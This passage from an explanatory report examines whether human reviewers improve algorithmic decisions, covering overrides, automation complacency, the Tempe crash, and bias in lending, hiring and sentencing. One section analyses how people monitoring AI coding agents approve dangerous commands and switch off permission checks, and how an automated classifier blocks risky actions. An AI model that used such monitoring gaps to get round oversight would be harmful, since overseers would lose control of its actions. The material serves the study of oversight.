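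The study had no group that worked without the detector, so it cannot show whether people did better with it than they would have done alone. They probably did, since earlier research finds that untrained people detect lies no better than chance. But they did worse than the accurate detector alone. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a real model was right 69% of the time, and letting people adjust or overrule it lowered accuracy to roughly chance.

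People can also fail by leaving the worst advice alone. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite research by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored a system's recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. An effective safeguard requires the opposite, because correcting bad recommendations improves accuracy the most, while changing good ones can easily make them worse. Reviewers who intervene mainly on good recommendations can reduce accuracy even if they rarely intervene.

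### Algorithm aversion and other causes of bad overrides

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice, often after seeing it err, even when the system is more accurate than the person. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews experiments on this behaviour. Some people still preferred human judgement despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People relied on an algorithm even less after seeing it repeat a mistake. They were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output, and some knowingly accepted lower accuracy in return for that control.

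Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales, students' grades or new arrests. Nobody can forecast these things perfectly, so even an excellent system will soon make a visible mistake. If a system is right 90% of the time, the chance of at least one error in its first ten cases is about 65%. A user who stops trusting a system after its first error will therefore abandon most good systems quickly. That error is poor evidence against the system unless the user also considers how often people get the same kind of case wrong.

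Overconfidence makes this worse. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart further from it. The correlation was moderate (0.34), so their confidence explains only part of how far they departed.

But aversion does not explain all bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a general dislike of algorithms does not explain why one group did better. The weaker judges chose the wrong cases to override. In hiring, managers may override a recommendation because they prefer certain kinds of applicant. In some experiments, ordinary people showed the opposite of aversion, giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Lee and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. Accepting too much advice causes different errors,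 which are part of the problem of monitoring reliable systems.

Experts may also give a score so little weight that it hardly affects their decisions. Lee and colleagues tested this during a selective American university's 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

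The officers thus protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between two models. But if a score has so little influence on decisions, a more accurate score may not improve them much either. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers were wise to put their own reading of the essays and references first. It also cannot show how they would have decided without a score, because every application came with one.

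### When a person and a system do better together

Many human-decision requirements rest on the hope that a person and a system together will do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of this hope. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. These experiments yielded 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement a human-decision requirement normally creates.

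The researchers expressed each result as an effect size, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone, with an average effect of +0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an average effect of −0.23. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would therefore have done better on average by using only the stronger of the two.

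The average combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect of +0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one study. The tasks had the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
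|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People looking at bird images must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 images, while those reading hotel reviews lost four more correct answers than they gained. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Under the break-even rule, this means that people could recognise when the AI was wrong about the birds, but with the hotel reviews they were close to guessing and had little basis for choosing which recommendations to override.

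This finding is a problem for human-decision requirements because, as AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks, and giving a person the last word on those tasks is more likely to reduce accuracy. The newest of these experiments are from mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as they do in most legal and administrative decisions. Combinations did somewhat better than the better of the two alone when people produced open-ended content such as text or images (+0.19), but that gain was not statistically significant. Explaining the AI's advice or showing its confidence level made no significant difference on average.

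These averages come from very different experiments, many of them short tasks with online participants, and the results varied widely. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right.

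When participants received this feedback, the average effect relative to the better partner was +0.12, compared with −0.17 when they did not. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, so this is only tentative evidence of an improvement. The contrast was clearer when the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones go with correct answers. But no study in the set randomly varied whether people received feedback, and the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

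Even if feedback works, many of the legally required decision-makers get little of it. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to a different judge. A hiring manager may hear that a new employee has quit but will not learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Organisations could report outcomes to their staff, but they could not report what would have happened in the cases they refused.

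Complementarity is easier to achieve when nobody has the final say. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements by a statistical rule reliably produces it. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because humans and AI made different kinds of error, which cancelled out. When judgements are combined this way, the person contributes information to every case, but an occasional lapse or strong impression does not automatically decide the result.

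### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

The best evidence that overrides can be a useful safeguard comes from Allegheny County, whose child-welfare tool scores each report from 1 to 20. Call workers use the score to help decide whether to open an investigation. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

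After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs. Database queries sometimes returned a zero for families that had a relevant history, so the tool showed the wrong score. Once the county had found the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and compare them with those the workers had seen, which gave them a natural experiment on how staff behave when a system is wrong.

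The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the original call and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says this access let them make better-informed decisions despite the fault. Requiring them to follow the score would have let more of the errors affect families.

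This fault was in the data, so somebody could discover it by looking at the correct records. Most forecasting errors cannot be found by rereading the file. A risk score can be based on accurate facts and sensible weights and still be wrong about a particular family, because nobody can know what will happen to that family. People are therefore more likely to improve on a system by checking its inputs than by making a rival forecast from the same facts.

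The fault was also a fairly mild test, since most of the scores shown were correct or very close to correct. The workers resisted wrong scores more than right ones, but this does not prove that their overrides improved accuracy overall. The reviewer in the worked example was more than five times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and still made the results worse. To apply the break-even rule in Allegheny County, researchers would also need to know how often workers overrode right scores and what then happened to the children.

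People may also notice errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on criminal sentencing in Maryland, where human errors sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Such a safeguard protects defendants from some errors but lets others through, so its effect on accuracy depends on which kind the system makes more often.

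## Why people are poor monitors of reliable systems

Some reviewers override too often or in the wrong cases. Others rarely intervene, so the system's errors go uncorrected. Failing to intervene does the most harm when an organisation relies on the reviewer and drops other safeguards, as Uber did with its test cars in Arizona.

### Watching for rare failures

The original argument comes from research on industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described engineers who automate as much as they can because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machinery and taking over when something goes wrong.

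Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, but somebody must still notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

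Even an operator who stays alert may be unable to check the system. A computer can apply its rules faster than a person can, and to more variables, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called even this "an impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for judging the results.

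Later research also found that people detect failures less often in systems that rarely fail, although the effect is weaker in simple tasks. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

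Suppose a reviewer checks 200 decisions a day. If the system is wrong once in 100 cases, the reviewer sees about two errors a day and stays familiar with what they look like. If it is wrong once in 5,000, the reviewer sees about one error every five working weeks. After thousands of correct results, careful checking feels like wasted effort, and on most days there is no error to find.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, describe four decades of research in which automation bias affected experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. But they found surprisingly little about automation bias in 35 systematic reviews of AI in government. Much of the evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, and it may not fully apply to a benefits office.

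### Too little time and little reason to disagree

An official who approves files has more to do than an operator watching a dial, but may have only seconds for each file. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and explored interface design, so they are weak evidence about error rates, but any office that sets a similar pace will have the same problem.

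Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing and can carry more personal risk. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation can blame the system, but one who wrongly rejects a good one has to defend that choice alone. The judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election may have been avoiding this risk. Some organisations make disagreeing more work, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor to approve some overrides.

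Zerilli and colleagues report that people use algorithms more critically when they are accountable for their decisions. This probably depends on which decisions they have to justify. If a manager asks for reasons only when somebody overrides the system, accountability will encourage people to agree with the system. Zerilli and colleagues also found some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected. In those cases the algorithm makes officials more confident without really testing their judgment, and they don't really check its output.

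Explaining a system's output does not reliably help people monitor it. The EU data protection supervisor's TechDispatch lists as a flawed assumption the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations were associated with good results only when people also received feedback, possibly because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look well founded, and people who never learn the right answer are then more likely to accept the wrong one. The analysis cannot confirm this because it measured how well people performed, not whether they accepted the system's answers.

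### Skills that fade with disuse

A monitor who notices a failure still has to know what to do about it. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may take over like a beginner, overcorrecting and making the process swing around its target. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after their own has declined from lack of practice.

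Operators who take over from automation also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over has no such preparation. Early automated plants could rely on monitors who had once run the process by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those manual skills.

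The most discussed recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who had grown used to this help became worse at working without it. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

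*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

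The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group that never used it, so the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that detection fell further at centres with higher starting rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can lose skill. But the larger drops at those centres could partly be chance, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

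A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
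|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their unadjusted rate was higher afterwards than before, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. The difference nearly disappeared when the analysis accounted for who performed each examination.

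The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they were using it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also could not rule out a modest loss. The odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp were 0.93 times as high after using AI as before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This overlaps with the Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89. Doctors may lose some skill after using AI, but neither study settles the question.

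### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

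| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected an object |
| 3.9 | The car left a bend, and an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but held back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

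The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and after each switch it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers had occasionally encountered them.

The engineers had added the one-second delay so that the system could discard false alarms and the safety driver could take over if the danger was real. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in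 the other three. Instead of using this safeguard, Uber relied on a person to watch for rare emergencies, which people do badly.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Records showed her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

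Vasquez looked away repeatedly during a short trip, so this was more than a mind wandering after half an hour of watching. But the NTSB considered long distraction of this kind a typical effect of automation complacency, and it found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the drivers. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

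The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its drivers, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* records that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

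### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents ask the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

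Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an early company figure showing that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and people often reject one simply because they want something different.

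Anthropic tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

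The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing individual commands. Nearly half of those who used it from the command line had set a rule that let practically any command run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Frequent approval requests had led people to give up the control that the requests were meant to provide.

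In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). This mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans that August. The user gets the decision back if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

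The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least effective where a second check could have helped.

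### Judges do not show the same pattern

In courts, by contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Judges often override them. Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to identify offenders who could avoid prison, and its influence on sentences fell over time. In one laboratory experiment, volunteers who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases.

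This is good evidence against the idea that people always come to defer to automated systems, but a judge's work differs from monitoring in ways that should reduce complacency. A judge has to decide every case and usually forms an opinion of the defendant without the score. Risk scores are also wrong often enough that people are unlikely to think them nearly perfect. Judges might defer more to a tool that was right 99% of the time, but researchers have not yet been able to test this in court.

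A high override rate does not rule out automation bias. A judge can reject many sound recommendations and still accept unsound ones without enough thought. To measure the bias, researchers need to know how often people accept wrong advice, but in bail and sentencing they can rarely tell which advice was wrong.

### What helps

The clearest measured gains come from having a second automatic system do the constant monitoring. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and Volvo's emergency braking performed well in simulation. These backups work best when engineers can specify the danger in advance, so they would be less help to an official who has to recognise an unfair refusal of benefits.

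Lower caseloads give people time to think, and TechDispatch recommends allowing enough time for review. In Anthropic's test, the share of testers who did not approve the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% later. This suggests that shorter sessions would help too, but not enough, since most testers approved the command even early on.

Reviewers could also look at fewer cases, and TechDispatch suggests checking samples. In the marking exercise, a person who checked 20 randomly chosen answers would have had a minute for each. If the AI had marked 10% of all answers wrongly, the sample would have had about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one error. Sampling can therefore reveal a common fault, but it does not correct the cases outside the sample. Workshop participants also preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses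 rather than check everything.

Another approach, which Zerilli and colleagues call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice. One version requires reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's, which produces an independent opinion but loses much of the time the system was supposed to save. Zerilli and colleagues warn that people tend to dislike designs that force them to pay attention. They also cite early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy reduces some of the effects of automation bias.

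Organisations can insert test cases with known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment, to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Using such cases to keep people alert is riskier. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study Bainbridge cited, operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work, so the system performed worse with the computer than without it.

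Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras to alert the second person when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving, so the car no longer depended only on Uber's software and an attentive driver.

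## How human discretion affects bias

A person with the final say can change who bears a system's errors, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Human-decision requirements are partly meant to correct a system's bias, but people have biases too. They may discriminate when they decide alone, or follow a system's advice more readily for one group than for another. Their existing beliefs about a group can also undo a designer's attempt to make the system fair.

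Researchers usually measure a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups. A disparity may come from discrimination or from differences in wealth, location or need, and these causes are hard to separate.

### Pandemic loans to Black-owned businesses

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies how racial disparities change when lenders replace manual work with software. It looks at the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government set up in spring 2020 to help small businesses keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders handed out the programme's money, about $800 billion.

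Bias is difficult to detect in ordinary lending because a lender that turns down a Black-owned firm may be responding to a real risk that the firm will not repay. This programme removed that risk for lenders because the government guaranteed every loan in full, even if the borrower turned out to be ineligible. The terms were the same for everyone, and each loan was fixed at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll. But some lenders received 100 or even 1,000 times their normal number of applications, and the government let them decide which firms to serve.

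Financial technology companies, or fintechs, automated almost the whole process, including payroll and fraud checks. Employees at many small banks did this work by hand, with considerable discretion over how they did it.

| Type of lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned firms |
|---|---|
| Fintechs | 26.5% |
| Four largest banks | 6.2% |
| Other large banks | 5.3% |
| Medium-sized banks | 4.1% |
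| Small banks | 3.3% |

The researchers inferred most owners' race from their names and locations. Some of these inferences are wrong, but a loan officer would have seen much the same clues.

Fintechs differ from banks in many ways besides automation, so the better evidence comes from 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated partway through the programme. Before automating, these banks made 4.4% of their loans to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6.0 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

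Removing human judgement cannot explain all of this increase. Software also makes small loans cheaper to process and helps banks serve neighbourhoods where they have no branch, and Black-owned firms tended to qualify for small loans. When Howell and colleagues compared loans of similar size to similar kinds of firm in the same area, the increase fell from 6.0 to 4.3 points, so differences in loan size, type of firm and location account for a little over a quarter of it. The remaining 4.3 points are roughly an upper limit on the contribution of human bias, since other relevant differences may not have been recorded.

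Two further results suggest that bias was a substantial part of it. First, automation tended to make a bigger difference in places with more hostility towards Black people. The researchers used six measures of this hostility, including racist Google searches and local segregation, and the pattern was statistically clear for four of them.

Second, an online marketplace called Lendio forwarded about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random, after allowing for loan size, location and the lenders' capacity. Applicants could not choose the lender. At fintechs, Black-owned firms were as likely as similar firms to get a loan from the lender Lendio had picked. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one, and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender. Fintechs funded a smaller share of Lendio's applications than conventional lenders did,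 so the difference was not simply due to fintechs being more willing to lend.

This is strong evidence that leaving routine choices to employees can harm a minority group. It is weaker evidence about ordinary credit decisions, where software has to predict who will repay and may learn from data that reflect past discrimination. Two of the researchers also had ties to Ocrolus, a company that processes documents for fintechs and supplied some of the data.

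### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

An employer can also automate one stage of a decision and leave the final choice to a person, which most human-decision requirements would allow. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

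In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, so the recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to the AI's interviews varying less from one applicant to the next than interviews by many different recruiters, while still responding to what each person said.

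In a survey, 5.98% of applicants in the human group reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% in the AI group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but it reflects applicants' perceptions. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports no evidence of actual discrimination by the recruiters. Perceptions still matter because people who expect unfair treatment may not apply. The AI also caused problems, as 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the software had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

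The experiment left the assessment of applicants to people. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a separate field experiment, compared recruiters' assessments with an AI tool's and found that the tool was substantially better at predicting applicants' later success in finding work. The recruiters' assessments also showed several cognitive biases that the tool's did not.

### Following advice for some groups more than others

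A tool that makes a recommendation at the same rate for two groups can still lead to unequal results if people follow it more often for one group. Suppose a tool recommends that 40 of every 100 Black offenders and 40 of every 100 white offenders avoid prison. If judges accept 80% of these recommendations for white offenders and 60% for Black offenders, 32 white offenders and 24 Black offenders avoid prison, a disparity that an audit of the tool alone would not find.

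Something similar may have happened with Virginia's risk score for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges departed systematically from the associated recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment predicted departures toward more lenient sentences, while being Black predicted departures toward longer ones.

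Judges may have had good reasons for some of this. For example, they may think young people are less to blame for their crimes, even though young people reoffend more often. The racial pattern is harder to justify, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest it may reflect bias against another group. But this is a correlation, and the judges may have responded to facts about the cases that the data did not record.

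In an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict defendants' risk, with or without a risk score. Seeing the score made predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the score itself. It also tended to raise predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the score reduced false positives for both groups, and that the unequal racial effect concerned high-risk defendants.

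Evidence from real courts is less worrying. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of 21 articles that found little sign that risk tools had widened racial or ethnic disparities, although few of the studies were of high quality. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rates, either overall or by race and gender, though a score that barely changes decisions is unlikely to change disparities much.

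*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the most direct test of the EU's approach to oversight. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some saw recommendations from a discriminatory system, and others from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

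Participants' decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, but their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system. Correcting the system therefore reduced bias more than having a person oversee it, though neither removed the bias completely.

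### How hiding a trait can widen the gap

People often try to make an algorithm fairer by stopping it from using a protected trait such as gender or race. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that this can make decisions less fair when a person has the final say. The person usually still knows the trait, and an algorithm that ignores it cannot correct their mistaken beliefs about it.

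In an invented example, an evaluator estimates how applicants will score on a test. Men average 71 and women 69, but the evaluator believes men average 75 and women 65. One version of the algorithm ignores gender and predicts 70 for everybody. The evaluator already thought the overall average was 70, so the prediction gives them no reason to change their estimates, and they continue to give men 75 and women 65.

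The other version predicts 71 for men and 69 for women. If the evaluator gives the algorithm's prediction three-quarters of the weight and their own belief one-quarter, their final estimates are 72 for men and 68 for women.

| Who makes the final estimate | Algorithm ignores gender | Algorithm uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Men 70, women 70 (gap 0) | Men 71, women 69 (gap 2) |
| Evaluator with algorithm | Men 75, women 65 (gap 10) | Men 72, women 68 (gap 4) |

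Hiding gender from the algorithm removes the gap between men and women when the algorithm decides alone, but widens it from 4 points to 10 when the evaluator decides. It also makes the evaluator's estimates less accurate. They are 4 points too high for men and 4 too low for women when the algorithm doesn't use gender, compared with 1 point too high and 1 too low when it does. Designers often have to give up some accuracy to reduce a disparity, but when the evaluator decides, letting the algorithm use gender improves accuracy and reduces the disparity.

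More generally, let δ be the gap the evaluator believes in, Δ the real gap and *w* the weight they give to the prediction. With the version that uses gender, the expected final gap is:

(1 − *w*)δ + *w*Δ

With the version that ignores gender, it stays at δ. In the paper's simplest case, with equal numbers of past cases from each group:

*w* = *n*τ² / (2σ² + *n*τ²)

Here *n* is the number of past cases behind the prediction, σ² is the variance of individual results, and τ² measures how unsure the evaluator is of their belief. More data and more doubt both increase *w*. If the evaluator has no doubt, τ² and *w* are zero, and even the best information doesn't change their belief. The model also assumes that the evaluator wants to be accurate, but somebody who simply prefers men could ignore the prediction.

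Gillis and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants estimated how well people had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people, which served as the algorithm's prediction. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it was calculated separately for each gender.

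Women had done slightly better than men, but participants estimated that women had done worse when the average ignored gender. When each gender had its own average, the difference in estimates disappeared. These preliminary results match the model's prediction, but the reason was more complicated than prejudice. Fewer women than men in the data had a university degree, and participants seem to have misunderstood how education related to each gender's scores.

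When the researchers instead compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw the combined average rated them about equally. Giving participants separate averages for men and women made their estimates more accurate but widened the gap between their ratings of similar men and women, this time in women's favour. So whether the information made decisions fairer depends on whether fairness means treating similar people alike or judging each group accurately.

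Many American "ban the box" policies stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Gillis and colleagues cite research by Agan and Starr, which found that these policies increased racial discrimination in interview invitations. One likely reason is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records guessed them from race.

A designer who tests only the algorithm's predictions may approve the version that leads to the most unequal decisions. This does not mean that designers should always include protected traits, because the law may prohibit it and a real gap in the data may itself be a result of past discrimination.

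### Biased algorithms and people who corrected them

Some algorithms are seriously biased, and the best-known example did not use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

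The disparity arose because the developers used future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but the health system spent roughly $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

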